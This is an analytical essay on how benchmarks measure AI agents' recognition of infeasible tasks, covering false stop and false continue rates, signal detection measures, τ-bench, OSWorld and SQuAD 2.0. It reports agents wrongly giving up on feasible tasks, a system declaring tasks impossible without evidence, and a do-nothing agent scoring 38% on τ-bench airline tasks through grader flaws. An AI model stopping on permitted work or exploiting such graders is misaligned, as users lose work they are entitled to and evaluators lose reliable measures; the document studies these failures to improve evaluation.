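| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

Cheng and colleagues interpret GPT-5.5's low rate of continuing on infeasible variants as a sign that it is better at telling feasible from infeasible tasks. But the two models that continued least on the variants also completed the fewest originals, so they may have been quicker to stop on every task. Without a false stop rate, we can't tell which explanation is right. The joint score in the appendix doesn't help because it counts both wrong stops and failed attempts as errors.

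The 107 infeasible τ-bench tasks come from originals that GPT-5.5 had completed while the set was being built, but in the evaluation it completed only 19.4% of the 165 τ-bench originals, or about 32. The builders may have allowed more attempts, or other conditions may have differed. One possible difference is the instruction to stop when a tool is missing, which could have caused false stops on some originals the model had completed earlier.

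The evidence of false stops is stronger for the best pair of models, in which Qwen3.5-122B planned the work and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out. The pair had a false continue rate of 2.6%, or about 28 of the 1,036 tasks. But if the human check is representative, around 55 of the 1,036 were still feasible. A perfect agent would have continued on all 55, and the benchmark would have counted each as a false continue. The pair therefore seems to have stopped on at least 27 or so tasks that it could have completed. This estimate is rough. Leaving out the 5 unexplained cases lowers the 55 to about 37, and some of the stops might be justified because the instruction also banned workarounds with unrelated tools.

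Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of the infeasible tasks when it worked alone. As a planner, it was given the same tasks with the same tools missing, so any cues in the tool lists were also the same. Cheng and colleagues think that planning first makes a model list the tools it needs, and they found that changing the planner mattered much more than changing the executor.

Letting a model reason at length before it answered had mixed effects. It lowered the false continue rate of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.7% to 61.1% and that of Qwen3.5-122B from 72.4% to 57.8%, but slightly raised that of the largest version, Qwen3.5-397B, from 40.0% to 44.7%. The decreases would fit with reasoning helping a model compare the request with the list, although reasoning could also just make the model more cautious.

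That increase may be partly due to wording. Without reasoning, the largest model generated a brief statement that it had no suitable tool. With reasoning turned on, it tended to offer help, such as a list of outside services the user could try. Cheng and colleagues counted an answer as a stop only if it contained "STOP" or an equivalent phrase, so offering such a list counts as continuing, even though the model has quite possibly detected that its own tools are insufficient.

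Other false continues came from models that answered without the missing tools, possibly from memory. It is hard to say how common this is, because Cheng and colleagues' counts of infeasible tasks each model "correctly completed" (223 for GPT-5.5 and 678 for Qwen3.5-9B) exactly match the models' false continues. Taken literally, this means every false continue ended in a correct answer. That contradicts their figures for the cost of continuing until the task fails, so the counts probably also include failed attempts.

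## What does the share of infeasible tasks give away?

Even if a test builder removes every trace of writing and editing, the mix of possible and impossible tasks can still give something away. Variant B of the meeting-room task uses the same sentence as its original, so the sentence can't help an agent decide whether the task is possible. But without knowing anything about room 4B, an agent that expects half of its tasks to be impossible has a reason to stop whenever it is unsure, while an agent that has never met an impossible task has a reason to keep trying.

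An agent could estimate the share of infeasible tasks from training on similar tasks, from earlier tasks in the same session, from a prompt that says some tasks are impossible, or from a special action for reporting infeasible tasks. Knowing this share changes how much evidence the agent needs before it stops, which affects both how often it gives up on feasible tasks and how often it keeps trying infeasible ones. If the share is constant throughout a test, knowing it doesn't help the agent tell which tasks are infeasible, whereas an odd name in a task might.

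### How often is a stop correct?

Suppose an agent stops on 60% of infeasible tasks and wrongly stops on 10% of feasible ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 tasks for two shares of infeasible tasks.

| Base rate | Correct stops | False stops | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 48 of 80 | 92 of 920 | 34% |
| 50% | 300 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 86% |

With *h* for the share of infeasible tasks on which the agent stops, *f* for the false stop rate and *b* for the base rate, the last column is

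P(infeasible | agent stops) = *hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

The agent behaves the same way in both tests, but when it reports that a task can't be done, it is usually wrong in the first test and usually right in the second. This is because the first test has many more feasible tasks that the agent can wrongly report as infeasible.

Overall accuracy is just as sensitive to the share of infeasible tasks. When 8% of tasks are infeasible, this agent judges feasibility correctly on 87.6% of them all, less than the 92% for an agent that never stops. When 50% are infeasible, this agent is correct on 75% and the agent that never stops on 50%.

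Existing tests cover much of this range. Infeasible tasks make up 50% of sets made of pairs, 31% of Cheng and colleagues' originals and variants combined, and 15% of WorkArena++. A higher share of correct stops on one test therefore doesn't show that an agent is better than one with a lower share on another test.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two classes apart from the readiness to give one of the answers. It would model an agent as forming, for each task, some level of suspicion that it is infeasible. For feasible tasks, these levels follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and for infeasible tasks the curve has the same shape but a higher centre. The agent stops whenever its suspicion passes some threshold.

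The *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The *response criterion*, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both can be calculated from the hit rate (the share of infeasible tasks on which the agent stops, or 1 minus the false continue rate) and the false stop rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false stop rate)

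*c* = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false stop rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half of the curve lies below its centre, and z(84%) is about 1 because 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre. A positive *c* means the agent is reluctant to stop, and a negative *c* means it stops readily.

Suppose a developer changes the prompt of the agent from the first example, and the agent now stops on 80% of infeasible tasks and 24% of feasible ones.

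| | Hits | False stops | z(hits) | z(false stops) | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| New prompt | 80% | 24% | 0.84 | −0.71 | 1.55 | −0.07 |

The agent's false continue rate has halved, from 40% to 20%, but d′ has stayed at about 1.5. The agent tells feasible from infeasible tasks no better than before and has only lowered its threshold for calling a task infeasible. Reporting only the false continue rate would make this look like a large improvement. Whether the lower threshold helps depends on the base rate of infeasible tasks. Total errors fall from 25% to 22% of tasks if half of the tasks are infeasible, but rise from about 12% to 24% if 8% are.

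An agent that knew the base rate could choose its threshold accordingly. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold *t* that produces the fewest errors is

*t* = d′/2 + ln[(1 − *b*)/*b*] / d′

For an agent with a d′ of 1.53 and a base rate of 50%, this gives a threshold of 0.77, and the agent stops on 78% of infeasible tasks and 22% of feasible ones. At a base rate of 8%, the threshold rises to 2.36, and the agent stops on about 20% of infeasible tasks and 1% of feasible ones. Its false continue rate would be 22% at the first base rate and 80% at the second, though its ability is the same.

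It is reasonable for an assistant to adjust to the base rate of infeasible tasks. In an office where people rarely ask for impossible things, it should need more evidence before it gives up, though less if carrying on could do permanent damage. But a test's builder chooses its share of infeasible tasks, which may be far from the share that users will produce.

d′ has limits too. It becomes infinite if an agent makes no errors of one kind, which can easily happen in a small test. A common remedy is to add half a task to the number of stops and one task to the total, so that no false stops among 30 feasible tasks counts as 0.5/31, or 1.6%. The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not be true of language models. And d′ measures how well an agent separates the classes, however it does so. The agent that stops at odd names has the highest possible d′ on a mix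 of originals and Variant As.

### Learning the rate from training and from earlier tasks

A model can learn the base rate of infeasible tasks in training without memorising any test items. Suppose a developer trains an agent on tasks from the same generator as the test, half of them infeasible, and rewards it for correct decisions. The agent earns the most reward by setting its threshold for a 50% base rate. If users then ask for something impossible only 8% of the time, an agent with a d′ of 1.53 and that threshold will make more than three-quarters of its stops on feasible tasks.

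Earlier tasks in the same session can have a similar effect. An agent that has found seven of its first ten tasks impossible has reason to expect the same of the eleventh. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a rate from a few observations, puts the chance at (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%. Paired tasks reveal even more. If an agent has just moved a meeting to room 4B and then gets the same request in a fresh copy of the calendar, it can guess that this is the impossible version. Starting each task in an empty session prevents both inferences, unless the agent keeps a memory between sessions.

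*Skeptic* (2026), a study of AI systems that develop skills for robots, describes a related kind of error. It lists cases in which the system closed a task as impossible although another run later solved it at least 90% of the time. In several cases, the system had a valid measurement, such as a rim 10.2 cm across, but drew a faulty inference from it. In two cases, it adopted the conclusion of a related task without any evidence of failure on the task at hand. The system was judging particular tasks rather than estimating a base rate, but these cases show how a verdict on one task can spread to another. The list contains only refuted claims, so it can't show how often claims of impossibility were wrong. In a corrected version of the setup, the researchers removed or rewrote the claims and required three distinct strategies before anyone could declare a task blocked.

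### When infeasible tasks cluster

So far we have assumed that the base rate is the same throughout the test. In practice, one application or sentence template may account for most of the infeasible tasks, perhaps because it is easy to think of things that a particular program can't do. The local base rate then helps an agent tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones, and the program's name becomes a surface cue.

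Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks concern an image editor, and 40 of those are infeasible, as are 40 of the other 900. The base rate of infeasible tasks is then 8% overall, but 40% for the image editor and 4.4% elsewhere. An agent that refuses all the image editor tasks and no others catches half of the infeasible tasks. It also wrongly refuses 60 of the 920 feasible ones, or 6.5%. Its d′ is 1.51, almost exactly that of the agent in the earlier examples, even though it checks only which program the request mentions.

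Within the image editor, this agent stops on every task, feasible or not, so d′ calculated there alone would show no ability to separate them. The overall figure doesn't show this because it pools all 920 feasible tasks. Templates can cause the same problem. If most requests of the form "fill in the field called ..." are infeasible, an agent can learn the form of the sentence and ignore the field's name.

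τ-bench has a real imbalance of this kind. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, 38% of its airline tasks but only 6% of its shop tasks are intentionally impossible. An agent trained on tasks in these proportions could learn to turn down airline customers more readily. The airline tasks also have a more basic flaw, which let an agent profit from the base rate without learning anything at all.

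### τ-bench and the agent that did nothing

In one airline task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable, and decline. The obstacle is the airline's rules rather than a missing file or tool.

The grader checks the final state of the database and sometimes also checks whether the agent's replies contain certain text. For the refund request, the expected final state is the original database, and there is no required text. An agent that returns immediately without reading the request therefore passes, as does one that looks up the fare and explains the rule.

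An agent that did nothing passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) this way. It also passed 6% of the shop tasks. A real agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. A second trivial agent, which output the whole database, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks, because a few more tasks required text that was stored in the database.

Repeating the test doesn't expose the problem. τ-bench's pass^k measure counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all *k* attempts. Most agents score lower as *k* grows because they succeed on some attempts and fail on others. An agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its score stays at 38% for any *k* while theirs fall.

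The 38% is the share of tasks that an agent can pass without acting, which is not quite the same as the share of impossible tasks. It would also include a feasible request for information if the grader required no particular text in the reply. In general, an agent that always gives the same answer scores the share of tasks for which the grader accepts that answer. For example, a system that abstains on every question in SQuAD 2.0 scores the share of questions that are unanswerable.

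#### What the checklist concluded

The do-nothing agent comes from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a wider review of ten agent benchmarks. The paper introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, whose 43 questions cover three areas. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grade correctly shows whether the agent succeeded. The third area is how the benchmark's builders report its results and limitations.

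The review found that τ-bench's expected results were too easy to reach by guessing or by leaving the database unchanged, which overestimated performance by 38%. It is less clear about which kind of validity failed. On *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the website that accompanies the paper, Zhu, Jin and colleagues give τ-bench 50 out of 100 for outcome validity and 100 for task validity, but the paper's introduction uses the do-nothing agent as an example of poor task validity.

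If the tasks are at fault, the builder has to replace them, but if the grading is at fault, the tasks can stay and the grader needs to check what the agent told the customer. Blaming the grading seems more accurate, because refusing a refund that the rules forbid is a sensible thing to test.

"Overestimated by 38%" doesn't mean that 38 points of every agent's score are undeserved, because a real agent can fail the tasks that need no action by granting the refund, or pass them by applying the rule correctly. The highest score among the 13 agents on Princeton HAL's public leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, original)* is 58.8%. That agent completed about 34% of the other tasks if it passed all 19 that need no action, and about 95% if it failed all 19. We would need separate scores for the two groups to know where in that range it falls.

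Four of the 13 agents score below 38%, so they do worse than an agent that does nothing. They may still be more useful, since they could have completed some bookings.

#### What changed later

Princeton HAL warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. It offers a second version with only the remaining 26. Removing the 24 tasks makes the scores more trustworthy, but it doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from passing by doing nothing, because a refund request can have a correct answer key and a clear policy and still need no action. If tasks that need no action were equally common in both groups, an idle agent could pass about 10 of the remaining 26.

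Running such an agent on the new version would answer the question and take almost no effort. The last item in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* is whether a benchmark reports results for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks in the review, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, got credit for this, because its builders had included a search engine in their results. An agent that does nothing shows whether a benchmark gives credit for silence. For a test of infeasible tasks, it would be useful to add an agent that declares every task infeasible, since its score shows how much an agent can earn from the base rate alone.

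*WebArena*, in which agents use copies of real websites, has the same weakness as τ-bench's airline tasks, but agents can pass far fewer of its tasks by doing nothing. The correct answer to some tasks is "N/A", and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that a do-nothing agent can pass about 4.4% of the tasks.

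### OSWorld's infeasible tasks

OSWorld tests whether agents can operate ordinary programs on a Linux computer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark, found that about 8% of the 361 tasks are impossible by design, usually because the program doesn't support what is requested. The agent is supposed to report these tasks as infeasible.

Because so few tasks are infeasible, an agent gains little by refusing everything, but its hit rate is also hard to measure. A later study counted 27 infeasible tasks. With so few, a hit rate of 60% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so agents that score 60% and 75% might be equally good. The false stop rate is much more precise because it is measured on the 334 feasible tasks.

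Labelling mistakes also matter more at a low base rate. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, slightly more than the share that is impossible by design. Many of these errors concern grading, but some make a task impossible by accident. One task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list", and the reviewers could not work out which list it meant. Suppose 2% of the tasks labelled feasible are really impossible. In 1,000 tasks with a base rate of 8%, a perfect agent would stop correctly on the 80 labelled infeasible and on about 18 others. The benchmark would count those 18 as false stops, so only 81% of the agent's stops would appear correct.

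The labels can also go out of date, because about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), XLANG Lab's account of a large round of repairs to its benchmark, mentions a task that relied on speedtest.net letting users export their results as a CSV file. The site later removed that option, which made the task infeasible even though no one had edited it.

#### Disputes over wording

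Many of the roughly 300 problems that XLANG Lab dealt with came from unclear instructions, and some of these concerned feasibility. "Download some image" is feasible, but "download some image in GIMP" is not, because it limits the agent to an image editor. Some tasks did not make that limit clear. Another task was to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where it was unavailable. An agent could reasonably say that the task was impossible or that Bluetooth was already off.

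In other cases, the builders had marked a task infeasible because they had overlooked a solution. One task asked for a change to the background of the code editor VS Code that they thought was impossible, but agents found an extension that did it. Other agents completed tasks marked infeasible by combining several programs. A false continue on such a task is due to an error in the benchmark's label.

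The builders could keep the labels correct by accepting the new solutions or by ruling them out. They say they mostly changed the graders and reworded instructions only where necessary, but Epoch AI says the same update affected most of the instructions. Some of the new wording restricts the method, with phrases such as "using only built-in features".

Such a phrase removes the ambiguity, but it could also become an edit trace. It would predict infeasibility if the builders added it mainly to tasks that would otherwise have had a workaround, but not if it is just as common in feasible tasks. Anyone with the task files could check by calculating the PMI between the phrase and each label, although the result would be uncertain with only 27 infeasible tasks.

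### Telling the agent that some tasks are impossible

Test builders often announce that some tasks are infeasible, partly for fairness, because an agent ordered to complete every task may think it isn't allowed to stop. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) give a detailed example in the prompts of a system they ran on OSWorld. The system has a gate that first judges whether a task is feasible, a planner that lists the steps and an executor that carries them out.

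The planner's prompt includes the warning "Not every task is guaranteed to be doable" and lists typical reasons, such as missing hardware, software that isn't installed and features that a program lacks. The planner has a field for explaining why a task may be infeasible, but must still produce a plan. The prompt thus indicates that the base rate of infeasible tasks is above zero, but doesn't give a number.

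The executor's prompt is contradictory. One part reads, "A small fraction of tasks may be impossible to do," and tells the executor to use the "fail" action as soon as it judges a task to be impossible. Another part states that the gate has already found the task feasible and that the executor should not second-guess this. The gate had rejected 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks and no feasible ones, which left 7 infeasible tasks among the 341 that went on to the planner. Only about 2% of the executor's tasks were therefore infeasible, so the statement that its task was feasible was nearly always true.

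In four of those seven tasks, the executor concluded in its reasoning that the task was infeasible, then deferred to the gate and carried on. It never used the "fail" action in about 9,100 model calls. The prompt may have discouraged stopping so strongly that the executor continued even after recognising the obstacle. Kumar and colleagues think the instruction contributed to these failures, but they report no run without it, so we can't tell how much.

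Besides giving a base rate, the gate's prompt has the model look for phrases that restrict the method, including "without extensions/plugins" and "using only [app]'s built-in features". These resemble the restrictions that XLANG Lab added to some instructions. The model is then supposed to check whether the program can do the task under that restriction. A model that skipped the check and reacted only to the phrase would also catch infeasible tasks if most tasks with such phrases were infeasible.

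#### A special action as an announcement

An action for reporting infeasibility reveals that infeasible tasks exist, even if the prompt never mentions them. Examples are the "report infeasible" action in WorkArena++ and the word "STOP" in Cheng and colleagues' work. Such an action would reveal the answer if it were available only in infeasible tasks, but if it is available in every task, it reveals only that the share of infeasible tasks is probably above zero.

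Leaving out the action for reporting an infeasible task also has a drawback, because an agent might explain the problem in words that the grader doesn't recognise and get no credit for noticing it. Offering the same action and the same prompt on every task seems better, provided that testers treat the resulting error rates as results for that prompt, because an assistant in ordinary use may have no such action and no warning.

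#### Does the announcement help?

An announcement might lower the agent's threshold, so that it stops more often on feasible and infeasible tasks alike. *c* would then fall while d′ stayed the same. Or it might lead the agent to open the room list before it tries to book a room, which would raise d′ by making the agent better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. To find out which has happened, a tester has to run the same tasks with and without the announcement and count both kinds of error.

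Luo and colleagues tested an instruction about abstaining. It increased correct stops by about as much as it reduced completed tasks, which looks more like a lower threshold for stopping than better judgement. But they counted completed tasks rather than false stops, so d′ can't be calculated, and differences of three or four tasks in 60 are small enough to be chance.

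## How well did adversarially written unanswerable questions hide the difference?

In 2018, reading-comprehension researchers were already trying to make unanswerable questions look answerable. In their tests, a system gets a paragraph and a question and has to mark the words in the paragraph that answer the question. The paragraph corresponds to an agent's environment, and an unanswerable question corresponds to a request for a room that isn't on the list.

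SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, at first had only answerable questions, which crowdworkers wrote while looking at a paragraph from Wikipedia. Since every paragraph contained the answer, a system could do well by choosing the words that seemed most related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs to make systems check whether there was an answer.

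### How crowdworkers wrote the questions

Each new question had to be relevant to its paragraph. Otherwise a system could reject it by counting the words they share. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asks for. If a question asks which company was founded in 1992 and the paragraph mentions no companies, a system can abstain for that reason alone.

One paragraph, for example, mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but a careless reader might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act". For both people and systems, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched such decoys.

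The workers wrote up to five questions per paragraph, were supposed to spend seven minutes on each paragraph, and were paid $10.50 an hour. Rajpurkar and colleagues showed them the existing answerable questions as inspiration, which encouraged them to write similar ones. The team then dropped the questions of anyone who had written 25 or fewer for an article, because many of these workers had misunderstood the task and quit.

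Unanswerable questions make up a third of the training set and about half of the development and test sets. In the training set, 157 of the 442 articles have none, so a system could learn that questions about certain subjects are answerable. Every article in the development and test sets has both kinds of question.

### What makes the questions unanswerable

Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 randomly chosen unanswerable questions from the development set and sorted them by type.

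| Type | How the question differs from the paragraph | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Adds or removes a word such as "never" | 9% |
| Antonym | Asks about the "decline" of rainforests that spread | 20% |
| Entity swap | Changes a name, number or date, such as "third" report to "fourth" | 21% |
| Mutual exclusion | Asks what a company gave away "unconditionally" when its offer had conditions | 15% |
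| Impossible condition | Sets a condition that nothing in the paragraph meets | 4% |
| Other | Asks for something the paragraph doesn't say | 24% |
| Answerable | The paragraph does answer the question | 7% |

The 7% is uncertain because the sample was small. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, checked 230 of the unanswerable questions and found answers to 10.9%.

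The other shares also depend on who sorts the questions. *Cause and Rationales for Unanswerability in SQuAD 2.0 Dataset*, a later and larger set of labels, has 3,106 test questions. Swaps of names and numbers make up 44% of these, and questions about missing information only 12%. The labels may favour questions that closely resemble an answerable one, which would make swaps look more common than they are.

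*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) treats every type except the answerable one as a form of invalid premise. That fits the question about the treaty less well than the one about the shrinking rainforests, because the treaty presumably has a name that the paragraph doesn't give. The distinction matters for surface cues because a reader who knows the subject can sometimes spot a false premise from the question alone, but must check the paragraph to see that information is missing.

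### Comparison with automatic negatives

Rajpurkar and colleagues also tested two automatic ways to produce unanswerable questions, or "negatives". One pairs an existing question with a different paragraph from the same article that shares many of the question's words. The other keeps the paragraph and edits the question by rule, replacing names and numbers with similar ones, or nouns and adjectives with their opposites.

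They trained and tested three systems on each kind of negative, mixed with the same answerable questions. The measure was F1, which for an answerable question is the overlap in words between the system's answer and the correct one. For an unanswerable question, it is 1 if the system abstains and 0 if it answers. The best system, a combination of a reader called DocQA and a language model called ELMo, got these averages out of 100:

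| Negatives | F1 |
|---|---|
| Rule-based edits | 89.6 |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 83.0 |
| Crowdworkers' questions (SQuAD 2.0) | 67.6 |

About half of the questions in each test were unanswerable, so these averages put a lower limit on how many of them the system recognised. To reach 89.6, it must have abstained on at least 79% of the rule-based negatives, even if it answered every answerable question perfectly. For the crowdworkers' questions, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 35%.

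On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, the system scored 66.3, people scored 89.5, and a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9. The people had an advantage because their instructions told them to expect both answerable and unanswerable questions for every paragraph. For the systems, the share of unanswerable questions rose from a third in training to a half in the test. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that this shift may be why tuning each system's threshold for abstaining helped slightly.

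The crowdworkers' questions were clearly harder to recognise than the automatic ones, even for systems trained on questions of the same kind. But we can't tell from this how much of the difference was due to surface cues. A rule-based edit might be easy to catch because it reads oddly, or because it plainly contradicts one sentence of the paragraph, which is a good reason to abstain. Retrieved paragraphs were often not very relevant to the question, which is also a good reason. A low score on SQuAD 2.0 could mean that its questions contained few cues or that the systems of 2018 were too weak to use them.

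### What the question alone reveals

Separating these possibilities requires a classifier that judges the questions without seeing the paragraphs. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained BERT to do this for SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and TyDi QA. Natural Questions pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia pages. TyDi QA contains questions in 11 languages, written by people who wanted to know the answers and had not seen the paired article. In both of these datasets, a question is unanswerable if the page doesn't contain an answer, so nobody wrote unanswerable questions on purpose.

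The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a question was answerable. The last column is the share of the full system's gain over the most common label that the question alone provides:

share = (question only − most common label) / (full system − most common label)

| Dataset | Most common label | Question only | Full system | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% | 29% |
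| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% | 58% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% | 57% |

Asai and Choi were somewhat surprised that the classifier reached only 63% on SQuAD 2.0. They suggest that the crowdworkers succeeded in making unanswerable questions resemble answerable ones. The classifier beat guessing by 13 points, while a similar classifier beat it by about 33 points on SNLI's hypotheses, although SNLI has three labels rather than two.

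However, the ratio makes SQuAD 2.0 look cleaner than the other datasets mainly because its full system did so well. The question alone adds nearly the same amount on all three datasets (13.0 points on SQuAD 2.0, 13.8 on Natural Questions and 12.0 on TyDi QA). But the full system for SQuAD 2.0 was among the best of its time, while the one for TyDi QA was a simple baseline. If we replace the full systems' accuracy with Asai and Choi's more generous estimate of human accuracy, the share falls to 52% on Natural Questions and 34% on TyDi QA, not far above SQuAD 2.0's 29%.

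The ratio also doesn't show what the full system relied on. A system that sees both question and paragraph may use the question's cues, ignore them or use them only when the paragraph is confusing. The 94.1% is close to the highest score a system could get by reading the paragraph without using those cues. If 7% to 11% of the questions labelled unanswerable do have answers, a perfect reader would disagree with the labels on 3.5% to 5.5% of a balanced test.

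#### When the question really is the problem

Not all of the 72.7% on Natural Questions is leakage. Asai and Choi looked at 50 questions that both the classifier and the full system had judged correctly. About a third were too vague or weren't valid questions, such as "history of 1st world war in Bangla language". Another asked "which of the following" would cause something, without listing the options. A person could correctly reject such questions without opening Wikipedia.

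Other questions asked for lists, such as the top 10 air defence systems. Natural Questions often counts these as unanswerable because an answer has to fit in one paragraph. A classifier that learns to reject "top 10" questions has learned a rule of the dataset, and a user who wanted the list would consider the rejection a false stop.

The classifier's errors are consistent with this. Among unanswerable questions in Natural Questions, it misjudged only 8.5% of the invalid ones but 33.9% of the ordinary factual ones whose page lacked the answer. SQuAD 2.0 has fewer obviously defective questions, so its 13 points probably come more from style.

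### The cues that remained

Negation was one stylistic cue. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that 89% of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions with "never" were unanswerable, as were 85% of those with "n't". The base rate was one third, so "never" had a PMI with unanswerability of about 1.4. In the four other datasets they examined, the shares ranged from 6% to 48%.

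They then added "n't" or "never" to every test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and counted how often models still gave the original answer. Models trained on the other datasets kept 48% to 94% of their score, so they mostly ignored the negation. The SQuAD 2.0 model's score fell from 75.6 to 2.0. Sen and Saffari attribute this drop to the annotation artifact rather than to an understanding of negation, even though the original answer is now wrong and the model was right to avoid it. The two SQuAD scores may not cover the same questions, because a model that abstained on everything would normally score about 50.

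In some questions, the telltale word is also part of what makes the question unanswerable. *Cause and Rationales for Unanswerability in SQuAD 2.0 Dataset* gives the example "What royalty hasn't attended Yale?" and labels "n't" as the only word responsible. But whether "n't" makes the question unanswerable depends on the paragraph. The question would be answerable if the paragraph named a prince who chose Harvard over Yale.

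Negation might account for up to half of the 13-point advantage over chance in the classifier's 63% score, but probably not all of it. Estimates of the share of unanswerable questions that involve negation range from 9% to 16%. If all of these contained a negative word, and 85% of training questions with such a word were unanswerable, then only about 1% of answerable questions would contain one. A guesser that labeled every question with a negative word "unanswerable" and all others "answerable" would then be right on 54% to 57% of a balanced test.

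#### Questions that no paragraph could answer

Yatskar found another possible cue in 21.3% of the 230 questions he checked. He calls these questions "entity salad", meaning nonsensical combinations of names from the paragraph or names that the writer made up. One question asks what would imply that a problem is "NQ-complete", apparently a garbled version of the mathematical term "NP-complete". No paragraph answers such a question, and a reader who knows the subject could reject it at once.

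Entity salad was much rarer in QuAC, where people ask about an article they can't see. It made up 5.5% of the 73 unanswerable QuAC questions in the same study, while 71.2% asked for information that the article could have contained but didn't. Yatskar thinks some of the SQuAD 2.0 questions would be unlikely to occur to anyone who hadn't read the paragraph. The SQuAD 2.0 crowdworkers had to write unanswerable questions using names from the paragraph, and recombining those names was an easy way to do it.

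A classifier that flagged every such question, and nothing else, would be right on about 61% of a balanced test. If it also flagged the negations, it would reach about 65% or more. BERT got 63%, so it probably missed some of the available cues, although some of the combinations may look nonsensical only to someone who has seen the paragraph. A larger model with more knowledge might well score higher on the same questions.

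#### Two groups of writers

The answerable and unanswerable questions were also written two years apart. In 2016, crowdworkers wrote the answerable ones and highlighted the answers. The people who wrote the unanswerable ones in 2018 had different instructions and worked with the earlier questions in front of them. A classifier may therefore be separating two groups of writers as well as two kinds of question.

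This doesn't matter to a test-taker, who can use any pattern that predicts the label, but it does matter for judging how well people can hide unanswerability. If the same people had written both kinds of question under the same instructions, the question-only score might have been lower than 63%, though the SNLI results suggest it would still have been above 50%.

#### Cues in the match between question and paragraph

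A question-only classifier can't detect cues that depend on both the question and its paragraph. Sen and Saffari measured one such cue, the share of a question's words that also appear in its paragraph. Of five models trained on different datasets, more recognised an unanswerable question when this overlap was low, and more answered an answerable question correctly when it was high. Requiring questions to be relevant to the paragraph had reduced this cue but not removed it.

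An attack on models trained on SQuAD 2.0 suggests a more specific shortcut. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) took answerable questions and added one sentence to each paragraph that repeated most of the question but inserted "not". For a question about which choice is "typically left independent", the new sentence included the words "base64 choice is typically left not independent". The paragraph still contained the correct answer, "encoding".

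The F1 of three models fell by 57 to 61 points. The models switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on between 38% and 45% of all questions. Tran and colleagues think the models look for the sentence that overlaps most with the question and decide from that sentence alone whether there is an answer.

Adding any sentence might confuse a model, so another attack they ran is a useful comparison. Its added sentence also resembled the question but had different names and some antonyms, and the answers to only 15% to 21% of questions changed from correct to "unanswerable". The sentence with "not" was more than twice as effective, but it may also have repeated more of the question's words, so we can't attribute the difference to "not" alone.

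The models could often still find the answer. When Tran and colleagues stopped the RoBERTa model from abstaining in the milder attack, its F1 rose from 58.0 to 75.1. A version trained without unanswerable questions scored 70.5. Training on SQuAD 2.0 had thus made the model better at finding the right answer among distractions, but also made it abstain too readily.

When Sen and Saffari deleted the question entirely, the SQuAD 2.0 model still scored 49.5, almost two-thirds of its normal score. That score mostly reflects the base rate and probably doesn't reveal a cue. In that set, 50.1% of the questions are unanswerable, so a model that abstains whenever the question is blank gets about the same result.

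### Recognising other unanswerable questions

A model that has learned to compare questions with paragraphs should also handle unanswerable questions from other sources. *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021) tested this with very simple questions. A model given only the sentence "John was born in New York" should abstain when asked "When was John born?"

A larger version of BERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0, correctly abstained on 78.4% of that dataset's unanswerable questions. On the new questions, it abstained on only 28.5% when the sentence contained nothing of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question. It abstained on 20.8% when the sentence contained a decoy of the right type.

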